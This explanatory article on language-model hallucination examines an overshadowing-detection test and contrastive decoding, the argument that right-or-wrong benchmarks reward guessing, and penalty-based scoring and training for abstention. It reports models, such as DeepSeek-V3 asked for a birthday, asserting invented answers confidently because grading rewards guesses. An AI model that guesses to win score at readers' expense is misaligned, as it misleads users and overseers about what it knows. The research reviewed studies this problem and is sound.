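The paper's example is a request for a famous African researcher in machine learning, to which a Qwen model replied with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian. If "machine learning" has displaced "African", removing "African" from the prompt should leave the popular names at least as probable as before. The test works as follows:

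1. Run the model on the full prompt, $X$, and record the probability of each possible next token.
2. Mask one token of the prompt to get $X'$, and run the model again.
3. In each run, keep only the candidates that are at least 1% as probable as the top one.
4. For every candidate $y$ that remains in both runs, compute $\log\frac{p(y\mid X)}{p(y\mid X')}$. The result is negative if the candidate is less probable with the full prompt.
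5. Add up the negative values and ignore the positive ones.
6. Add a reward for each candidate that remains only with the full prompt. Zhang et al. call these escaping tokens, because they have escaped the influence of the popular fact.
7. Repeat with the next token of the prompt until one of them appears to be overshadowed.

The result for each masked token is the indicator:

$$\text{Indicator}=\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{both}}\min\!\left(\log\frac{p(y\mid X)}{p(y\mid X')},\,0\right)+\sum_{y\,\in\,\text{full only}}\left(\log p(y\mid X)-\min_{s\in S}\log p(s\mid X')\right)$$

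Here $S$ is the set of candidates with negative values in step 4. An escaping token has no usable probability under the masked prompt, so the formula uses the lowest probability among the candidates in $S$ instead.

This invented example has four candidates and treats each surname as one token. Moustapha Cissé, who is Senegalese, is a correct answer. The first column of numbers is for the prompt without "African". The other two show what might happen with the word included, first in a model that mostly ignores it and then in one that uses it.

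| Candidate | Without "African" | With it, mostly ignored | With it, used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Hinton | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| LeCun | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Cissé | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Sum of negative values | | −0.62 | −1.49 |
| Reward for Cissé | | 0.41 | 3.00 |
| **Indicator** | | **−0.21** | **1.50** |

In the middle case, the value for "Bengio" is $\log(0.54/0.60)=-0.11$, and "Hinton" and "LeCun" contribute −0.22 and −0.29. Without "African", "Cissé" falls below the cut-off of 0.006, so it counts as an escaping token. Its reward is $\log 0.03-\log 0.02=0.41$, which is too small to offset the negative sum, so the indicator is negative. The model is about to write "Bengio". In the last column, the reward outweighs the negative sum, and the model is about to write "Cissé".

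### Which sign is the warning

In this example, the indicator is negative for the wrong answer. The paper states the opposite, that a negative value indicates "proper generalization without overshadowing" and a positive one indicates a hallucination. By that rule, the test would classify Bengio as correct and Cissé as a hallucination. The paper's statement appears in both the preprint and the published version.

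The rest of the method supports reading a negative value as a warning. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues explain that the reward shows whether escaping outweighs overshadowing, and a larger reward makes the indicator more positive. Huang and colleagues reused a simpler version of the test, without the reward, and took the token with the most negative sum as the overshadowed one. The mistake probably comes from the 2024 version, in which Zhang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for escaping tokens and treated a high score as a warning. In the 2025 paper, they turned the penalty into a reward but seem to have kept the old interpretation.

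Even with the sign corrected, the test can miss the same errors that comparing repeated answers would miss. If displacement were complete and "African" had no effect, every ratio would be 1, every logarithm would be 0, and there would be no escaping tokens. The indicator would then be 0 even as the model wrote "Bengio".

The negative sum measures how much a word lowers the probability of the popular candidates. In the table it is more negative for the model that uses "African" well, and only the reward makes that model's indicator positive. The reward depends on a sharp cut-off. If Cissé's probability without "African" were 0.007 instead of 0.001, he would be a candidate in both runs and there would be no reward. The indicator in the last column would then drop from 1.50 to −1.49 and falsely flag a correct answer.

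### How well the test predicts errors

Zhang and colleagues tried the test on two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 Chat and Mistral, and on three groups of tasks:

- MemoTrap asks for something that goes against a familiar pattern, such as ending "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts".
- NQ-Swap supplies a passage in which a random name has replaced the correct answer to a question, and expects the model to give the replacement.
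- The group's own Overshadow data contains invented facts and random-token statements.

Many of these errors are not hallucinations in the sense of confident falsehoods. A model that ends the proverb with "words" has failed to follow an instruction. NQ-Swap marks a model wrong for giving the true answer from memory, because the task measures faithfulness to the passage.

The test's reported accuracy ranged from 18.1%, for Mistral on history-of-science questions, to 53.3%, for Llama on random tokens. For comparison, the researchers asked the models whether they were confident in the answer they were about to give. That method scored between 0% and 5.3%.

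The paper does not define this accuracy or report a false alarm rate. It is unlikely to be ordinary accuracy, the share of answers a method correctly sorts into right and wrong. Llama got 71% of the proverbs wrong, so a warning on every proverb would score 71% on that measure, about twice the test's 35.8%. The 0% scores for asking the model are also hard to explain that way, because a model would have to express confidence every time it was wrong and doubt every time it was right.

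The figures make more sense as the share of errors that each method flagged. If so, the masking test missed between 47% and 82% of errors, depending on the task and model. Without a false alarm rate, the errors it caught are only weak evidence that the test works, since flagging 36% of answers at random would also catch about 36% of the errors.

False alarms could add up quickly, because the test keeps masking tokens until one appears to be overshadowed. Suppose each harmless token had a 5% chance of triggering a warning, independently of the others. A prompt with ten such tokens would then trigger a false alarm about 40% of the time.

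The 2024 paper used a more informative measure, the F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct. Scores ranged from 42.1% to 84.3%, with a warning threshold chosen separately for each model family. These scores should also be compared with a baseline, such as warning about every answer. On a set of questions about celebrities, Mistral 7B was wrong 80.6% of the time, so constant warnings would give an F1 of 89%. The test scored 64.1%, and it also scored lower than constant warnings would for both Llama models on that set, assuming the error rates and F1 scores come from the same questions.

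The test did better on random-token data with Phi-2, a smaller model that made fewer errors. With 50 popular statements for each rare one, it scored 84.3%, while warning every time would have scored 64%. This suggests the masked probabilities carry some information about errors, at least in artificial data.

### Using the same comparison to change the answer

The researchers also use the masked prompt to correct the answer. Their method is called CoDA, short for Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge. Once the test has identified an overshadowed token, CoDA gives each candidate a new score:

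$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')$$

For escaping tokens, CoDA again uses the lowest masked probability in $S$. It then chooses the candidate with the highest score. In the middle column of the example, Bengio scores −0.11, Hinton −0.22, LeCun −0.29 and Cissé 0.41. CoDA therefore writes "Cissé", although the model gave that name a probability of only 3%.

The subtraction favors candidates that the masked word makes more probable, whether or not they are correct. If adding "African" doubled some other name's probability from 0.7% to 1.4%, that name would score 0.69 and rank above Cissé. If "African" had no effect, every remaining candidate would score 0, so CoDA would have nothing to amplify.

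CoDA improved on greedy decoding in every task the paper reports. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the expected one.

| Task | Llama, greedy | Llama, CoDA | Mistral, greedy | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
| Proverb translation | 47.5 | 56.2 | 49.4 | 58.6 |
| Hate speech prevention | 9.0 | 16.0 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| History of science | 33.4 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 43.7 |
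| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Invented facts about time | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

The gains are large, but the models still answered more than 70% of the NQ-Swap questions incorrectly. Simply asking the models to reason step by step achieved part of the NQ-Swap improvement, raising their scores to 19.2% and 19.5%. The comparison leaves out context-aware decoding, an earlier method cited by Zhang and colleagues that subtracts the predictions a model makes without the passage from those it makes with it.

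Choosing the most consistent of several sampled answers did worse than greedy decoding on some tasks, lowering Llama's score on random tokens from 20.8% to 16.4%. The researchers suggest that this method reinforces the popular answer, as one would expect if most of the samples contain the same error. Repeating the neglected condition in the prompt did not reliably help either. In the 2024 experiments on celebrities, it lowered Llama 2 13B's error rate from 86.1% to 80.8% but raised Mistral's from 80.6% to 82.7%.

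CoDA can also harm answers that were already correct. The preprint reports results for Llama 2 7B on five general tests. The model's score fell from 75.6% to 73.8% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It rose by 0.3 to 2.2 points on the other three. The preprint describes performance as comparable overall, and the published version omits these results.

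*Accept or Repair* (2026) found a similar trade-off in contrastive decoding. It compared methods at several strengths, and the settings that helped most with altered passages like those in NQ-Swap lowered scores on ordinary ones. A newer method in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) reduces this problem. With Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it raised a combined score for both kinds of passage by an average of 6.5 points over greedy decoding. These methods are meant to make a model follow a passage, so their success does not show that they can warn of a false answer from memory.

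### Timing, cost and reach

The masking test can produce a warning before the model writes anything, while comparing answers requires finished ones. But it covers only the next token. If the model will begin with "One well-known African researcher is", the candidates at the start are words such as "One" and "A", and the names appear several tokens later. To catch the error, the software would have to repeat the test just before the name. The warning would still come before the name is written, but the software would need to know when to run the test.

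Each masked token requires another pass through the model. A 12-token question needs up to 12 extra passes, which can run in parallel, while a prompt with a 2,000-token document could need 2,000. The researchers tried limiting the candidate tokens with four standard language-processing tools, most of which look for names of people, places and organizations. CoDA's scores remained similar, between 25.4% and 29.1% on NQ-Swap with Llama. However, a tool that looks for names would normally skip words such as "singer" and "not", which are the words that matter in some of the researchers' examples.

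Masking single tokens can also miss a condition that the prompt expresses more than once. If a question asks for "an African researcher from Senegal", removing "African" changes little because "Senegal" remains, even if the model is using the condition.

The test also needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens, which commercial services often withhold. The prediction results come from two small models released in 2023. The paper does not test models that reason at length before answering, in which a neglected word might come up again during the reasoning, or the error might begin there, long before the final answer.

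Even a perfect version of the test would catch only some hallucinations, because it can only detect when a model neglects something in the prompt. Suppose a user asks for the birth year of an obscure painter, which the model has never learned. The model may use every word of the question and still invent a year. Masking the painter's name would change the probabilities, as it should, so the test could find nothing wrong. Probes on hidden states do not have this limit, because they check the model's computation for signs of error instead of checking for a neglected word.

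## How training and scoring reward guessing

A model that never learned an obscure painter's birth year often invents one instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads a model to produce some false statements even if its training text contains none. Post-training then fails to remove them, they argue, because most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting ignorance.

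"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1. His birthday is in autumn. None of the replies expressed doubt, although the changing dates suggest that the model had no firm answer.

The preprint appeared in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The new title states the practical half of the argument, that tests which count only right answers reward guessing. The revision also includes an experiment, and the guide to its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, describes running four frontier models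 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, under different instructions about when to abstain.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

The theoretical half of the argument connects two tasks. One is generating text, and the other is classification, which here means judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier if one treats the statements it finds probable as valid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that classifies badly must also generate errors:

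$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of plausible statements that are valid and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible statements that are errors. The bars give the number of statements in each set.
- $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the base model writes a statement from $\mathcal{E}$.
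- $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate as a classifier ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$.
- $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes the statements it accepts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

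The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, while each error makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test. The total weight of the accepted errors in the test is therefore at most half the probability that the model generates one of them.

If the classifier rejects valid statements, the share of the training distribution it rejects is twice the weight of those statements in the test. The model generates rejected statements with the same probability, to within $\delta$. Some of these are valid, but each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so their total probability is at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. The rest are errors. Adding the two cases gives the inequality.

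For questions, the same bound holds with the largest number of valid answers to any question in place of $|\mathcal{V}|$ and the smallest number of wrong ones in place of $|\mathcal{E}|$. Take a person whose birthday the model has never seen, and suppose that it gives each of 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know." Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects everything. It gets the wrong dates right and the true one wrong, which makes $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ 0.5. Since the model accepts nothing, $\delta$ is 0. The bound is

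$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\times0.5-\frac{2}{364}-0\approx0.995$$

and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

Now suppose the model always writes "I don't know", although the training text always gives a date. It never makes an error. As a classifier it still rejects the true date, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ stays at 0.5, but it accepts "I don't know", which it always writes and the training text never contains. $\delta$ is therefore 1, and the bound falls to about −0.005, which rules out no error rate. A model can avoid errors by abstaining, but only if its output differs from the text it learned from.

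Pretraining discourages such a difference, for much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues give for why base models are calibrated. If the model too often or too rarely wrote the statements it accepts, scaling all their probabilities by a common factor would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the rate at which the training loss changes under this scaling, so a model that training can't improve by such scaling has a $\delta$ of 0. Their argument doesn't require full calibration, because $\delta$ concerns only one confidence threshold.

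A model can classify badly because it is unsuited to the task. A trigram model, the standard kind in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't use a "she" or "he" earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If both cases are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Tokens cause a similar problem in spelling. DeepSeek-V3, which receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few multi-letter tokens, repeatedly counted two or three Ds in it. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, spelled out the word and found one.

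### The singleton rate

Some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so a model must have seen it to get it right reliably. For such facts, the theory uses the singleton rate to estimate how much a model has not seen.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays: five about Einstein, three about a famous singer and one each about two local politicians. The politicians are singletons because each appears exactly once. The singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$, is the number of singletons divided by the number of statements, here 2/10 or 20%. Dividing by the number of people instead would give 50%.

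Alan Turing devised the underlying estimate, which uses the share of a sample made up of items seen once to approximate the chance that the next item will be new. If two of ten statements each concern a politician mentioned only once, an eleventh from the same source would have roughly a 20% chance of concerning somebody absent from the first ten. The model could memorize both politicians' birthdays, since the errors come from people it has never seen. The share of people mentioned once only estimates how often such people come up.

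For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays it is

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\delta-\frac{2}{364}-\frac{6\ln N+35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of training statements and 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The paper's summary is that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That holds only approximately and for large datasets. With a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model, a million statements guarantee an error rate of about 8%, and 100 million guarantee about 18%. For ten statements the formula guarantees nothing.

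The bound is close to the best possible, because the paper also describes an efficient method that stays calibrated with an error rate close to the singleton rate. The theorem assumes that each answer is random and unrelated to the others, and that it can be written in only one way. But many real facts are partly predictable. For example, a model that has never read about a particular Portuguese painter can still probably guess her native language.

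This cause of error differs from knowledge overshadowing, which requires a more common competing fact. A birthday the model never saw in training has no such competitor, so the model's probability should be spread over many dates. Repeating the question would then produce different answers, as it did for Kalai's birthday, making the uncertainty easy to detect.

### Why post-training keeps the guesses

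Developers could use post-training to teach a model to write "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns $p$ points on average and an abstention earns 0. Guessing therefore scores better on average even for an unknown birthday, where $p$ is 1/365.

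Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of the 100 questions on a test that counts only correct answers. The first abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses and gets 10 of them right, so it scores 70 but makes 30 false statements. The second model ranks higher, so a developer who chooses by score will choose the model that hallucinates.

To see how common such grading is, the researchers examined ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10, but its rating guide suggests that "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

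The researchers argue that adding a separate hallucination test would do little to reduce the incentive to guess, because a model that abstains would still lose points on all the other tests. Web search doesn't remove the incentive either, since guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The audit shows what the tests reward, but not how strongly developers train models to do well on them. The preprint also contains no experiment that changes only the grading.

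Post-training changes calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, but the match is weaker after reinforcement learning, which has a model try out answers and makes the ones that earn a higher reward more likely. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training also worsened calibration in newer open models.

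This loss of calibration need not be bad in itself. In a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, like the preprint he co-wrote, Vempala points out that post-training reduces hallucination and calibration together. The inequality also implies this, because if a base model's errors follow from its match with the training text, a model that stops making them must depart from that text, and $\delta$ must grow. But in the multiple-choice results, each option has a stated or computed confidence and no abstention is involved, so a gap between confidence and accuracy makes that confidence less trustworthy as a warning.

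### Scoring with a confidence threshold

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize errors and tell the model the penalty. Each question would come with a confidence threshold, $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above 0 exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that answers with a 50% chance of being right scores $0.5-0.5\times3=-1$ on average, and one with an 80% chance scores $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$.

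| Threshold $t$ | Cost of an error | Average score at 50% confidence | Average score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. The preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2 points, but a 2-point penalty would set the threshold at two thirds.

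Some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers, as did earlier hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks, including those for programming, to state such a penalty in their instructions. If the penalty is unstated, developers can reasonably disagree about how cautious a model should be, and a model tuned for one penalty does worse under another. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best at every threshold by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds $t$, the threshold set by the penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration, and a tester can check it by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at different thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence.

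The scheme has only three outcomes, and a hedged answer such as "Possibly July 3" does not clearly fit any of them because it is neither a flat assertion nor an abstention. The scheme also penalizes a small error as much as a dangerous one.

### Telling a model the stakes

Behavioral calibration requires that a model respond sensibly to a stated penalty. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses only a prompt. They asked the model for a confidence score, listed five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and stated the payoffs: 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know." At 70% confidence, the expected payoff for answering is $0.7-0.3=0.4$, the same as for "I don't know," so answering is worthwhile only above 70%.

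When a model abstained, the researchers then required its best guess. This showed whether it had withheld mostly wrong answers or just answered less often. They summarized the result as

$$J=\Pr(\text{abstain}\mid\text{guess wrong})-\Pr(\text{abstain}\mid\text{guess right})$$

$J$ is 1 for a model that withholds all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and 0 for a model that withholds answers at random.

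On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions without the I-CALM prompt, and 53.3% of its answers were wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56.4%, 35.5% of those answers were wrong, and its $J$ rose from 0.04 to 0.44. Llama 3 8B answered 44.7% of the questions with the prompt, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 68.3% to 51.5%. Merely permitting Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" made it abstain on 99.8% of the questions.

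A simpler method did slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues ranked the model's answers by stated confidence and kept the same number; 32.3% of these were wrong, and $J$ was 0.48. I-CALM did better than this ranking for Llama and for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where it reduced the share of wrong answers from 44.4% to 32.2%. Averaged over the three models, $J$ was 0.44 with I-CALM and 0.36 with the ranking.

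However, the models did not decide whether to answer by calculating which choice would score higher. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only when it was more than 99% sure, but its share of wrong answers barely changed, from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40 reduced that share to 28.5%. But a right answer earned only 1 point, so the model should always have abstained, and it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it could produce.

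Stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions may make a model more cautious without making it use the confidence threshold that the penalty implies. Scores under the proposed system would then measure both how well models follow such instructions and how well they judge what they know.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Developers can also apply the penalty during training. In *TruthRL* (2025, later presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026), Wei, Yang and colleagues ran the comparison that the preprint lacks. They trained the same models by the same method with two different rewards. The first gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The second differs only in giving 0 for an abstention, which makes it the scoring rule above with a threshold of 0.5.

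The method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the spread of the rewards. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention, the first reward gives both −1. Both equal the average, so the model learns nothing from them. The second reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. The average is then −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely. When most of the answers in a group are right, the average is above 0 and training makes abstention less likely. The model can therefore learn to abstain mainly on questions it tends to get wrong.

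The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The figures are percentages of all questions, and the model abstained on the rest. Wei and colleagues count every factually incorrect response as a hallucination.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
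| None (prompt only) | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
| Copying reference answers | 24.8 | 75.2 | 41.1 | 58.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward all but eliminated abstention, as the incentive account predicts. Without documents, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2 points. The three-level reward cut wrong answers by well over half, both with and without documents, but accuracy was lower than with the right-or-wrong reward, by 5.7 points without documents and 7.8 with them. A test that counts only accuracy would therefore rank the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward higher, even though it makes far more false statements.

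The model trained with the three-level reward was still often wrong when it answered. Without documents, it answered about half of the questions, and 40% of those answers were wrong. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, it answered 16.0% of the questions wrongly and 8.2% correctly. At a threshold of 0.5, it should have abstained on most of those questions, and always abstaining would have scored better.

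Training a model on answers it doesn't know can also damage its ability to give answers it does know. When Wei and colleagues taught a model to reproduce reference answers, whether or not it knew them, its accuracy without documents fell from 32.1% to 24.8% (second row of the table), though the format of the training answers may have contributed. Kalai and colleagues cite a related result from 2024, in which fine-tuning on new facts at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

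A separate experiment, with a different model, reward and grading method, was less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a reward that depends on a threshold $\tau$ stated in the prompt. A right answer earns $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and an abstention 0. These are the scores of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by $1-\tau$, so the same answers are worth giving under both. The researchers trained four variants, three times each, on 504 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and tested them at two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85.

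Stating the threshold to the untrained model had little effect. The model answered 79.4% of the TriviaQA questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong, for an average score of −0.141. Reinforcement learning raised the average score to between −0.027 and 0.009, about the same as never answering. But the differences between the variants changed direction between runs, so the experiment did not establish which training choices helped.

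If the model answers in every sample for a question, the threshold subtracts the same penalty from each reward, and comparing rewards with the group average cancels it. The penalty affects training directly only when a group contains both answers and abstentions, and a model that rarely abstains at first produces few such groups.

Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a second copy, the selector, to judge whether a proposed answer was right. The system showed an answer only if the selector's calibrated estimate exceeded the threshold. Compared with a filter based on the original model's judgment of its own answers, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Its average score was 0.042, compared with 0.024 for the filter. Most of the extra answers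 came at the 0.85 threshold, where the filter had let through only two of 2,000.

The improvement only partly carried over to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. The selector scored −0.012 there, better than the filter's −0.031 but worse than never answering. Part of the deficit came from grading by exact wording. In a sample of 150 responses from both question sets, a reviewer found 40 right answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong. With the reviewed labels, the NQ-Open score rose to −0.004.

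The selector gives its warning only after the answer is complete. Neither experiment examined which internal features control abstention. In both, the models learned to abstain in ordinary words, whereas some other methods add a special token for uncertainty.

### What current models do

Some tests now penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount and abstentions leave it unchanged, so a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. Answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5.

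When the test launched in November 2025, frontier models scored slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67 and has the highest accuracy, 79%. The improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores, because version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", on which Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest value, 4%. This does *not* mean that 4% of its answers are wrong. The rate counts wrong answers as a share of all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

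$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

When Gemini 4 Carbon does not give a fully correct answer, it gives a wrong one about 4% of the time and otherwise mostly abstains or answers in part. If it hypothetically answered 40% of the questions correctly, it would answer 4% of the other 60% wrongly, which is 2.4% of all questions.

The published figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply a very different hallucination rate, roughly 57%. If the net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 mean that the model answered about 12% of questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the 21% it did not answer correctly. The leading model on the net score thus seems to guess more often than it abstains when it lacks the right answer, but its accuracy is high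 enough that only about one in eight of its attempted answers is wrong.

A model's hallucination rate can rise as it learns. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Of the 50 questions it did not get right, it answered 10 wrongly, so its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 50% (10 of 20), although it still gives only 10 wrong answers. A model that abstained on everything would have a rate of 0. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third on the hallucination list at 8%.

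The rate measures a model's tendency to guess, which the incentive account is about. The risk to a reader depends on what share of the answers the model gives are wrong. Neither figure shows whether the model hedged its wrong answers.

Rankings have started to include such measures. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that the company's overall index of model ability gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. This is a step toward what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but accuracy still has twice the weight, and the index does not specify a threshold for each question.

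### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that finished language models need not hallucinate, contrary to the claims of several papers. Their lower bounds apply only to calibrated base models. They describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and writes "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though it isn't very useful. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the preprint, also argues that hallucination is avoidable. Accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but a model can abstain on those.

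Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid errors by giving up calibration while still saying new things. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala in which a model generates statements without a prompt. A model innovates if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data. If it does, then under two assumptions it almost certainly gives some probability to false ones:

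$$\Pr\bigl(g(H)>0\bigr)\;\ge\;1-\frac{K}{|U|}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the probability that the model writes a false statement, $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements, and $|U|$ is the number of statements absent from the training data. The first assumption is that true statements are rare among all possible ones, which makes $K/|U|$ tiny. The second is that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true.

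The proof takes one line. If at most $K$ of the $|U|$ unseen statements are true and the model can't tell which, then each one it might write has at most a $K/|U|$ chance of being true. A second theorem shows that if $K/|U|$ is one in a million, there is at least a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the probability a model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. More training data does not help as long as the model keeps generating unseen statements.

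The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which rules out inferring new facts from the training data, the main reason for building a language model. Suppose the training data gives two people's dates of birth but never compares their ages. A model can work out who is older, yet the assumption makes the right conclusion no more likely than its opposite. Das and Srivastava allow the probabilities of unseen statements to differ by a limited factor, which weakens the assumption without removing it. The assumption is reasonable for random birthdays but false for arithmetic or inference.

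Das and Srivastava's experiment does not settle how far the result extends. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. The judges, human and machine, decided only whether a sentence could be a review, not whether a factual claim was true. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's statements could reduce hallucination while innovation continues.

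Systems that can abstain face a further limit. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers programs that must respond to each yes-or-no question with "yes", "no" or an abstention. Always abstaining prevents all errors, so Imamura asks how many questions such a program can be guaranteed to answer correctly.

In a formal theory of arithmetic that is free of contradictions, some sentences can be proved, some can be refuted, and some can be neither proved nor refuted. Suppose a program is meant to answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. Logicians proved decades ago that any program that always responds must err or abstain on some sentence that the theory can prove or refute. A program that searched for a proof and a refutation at the same time would eventually answer all of these sentences correctly, but it would run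 forever on the others and never report that it doesn't know.

Imamura presents this as a worst-case result that gives no estimate of how often real models hallucinate. The result also doesn't cover all of mathematics. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can in principle decide whether any sentence is true, without error or abstention.

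## The internal circuit that decides between answering and declining

A model that can write "I don't know" does so in reply to some questions and answers others. Researchers have traced parts of the computation that determines which it does, and have found signals that predict the outcome before the model writes its first token.

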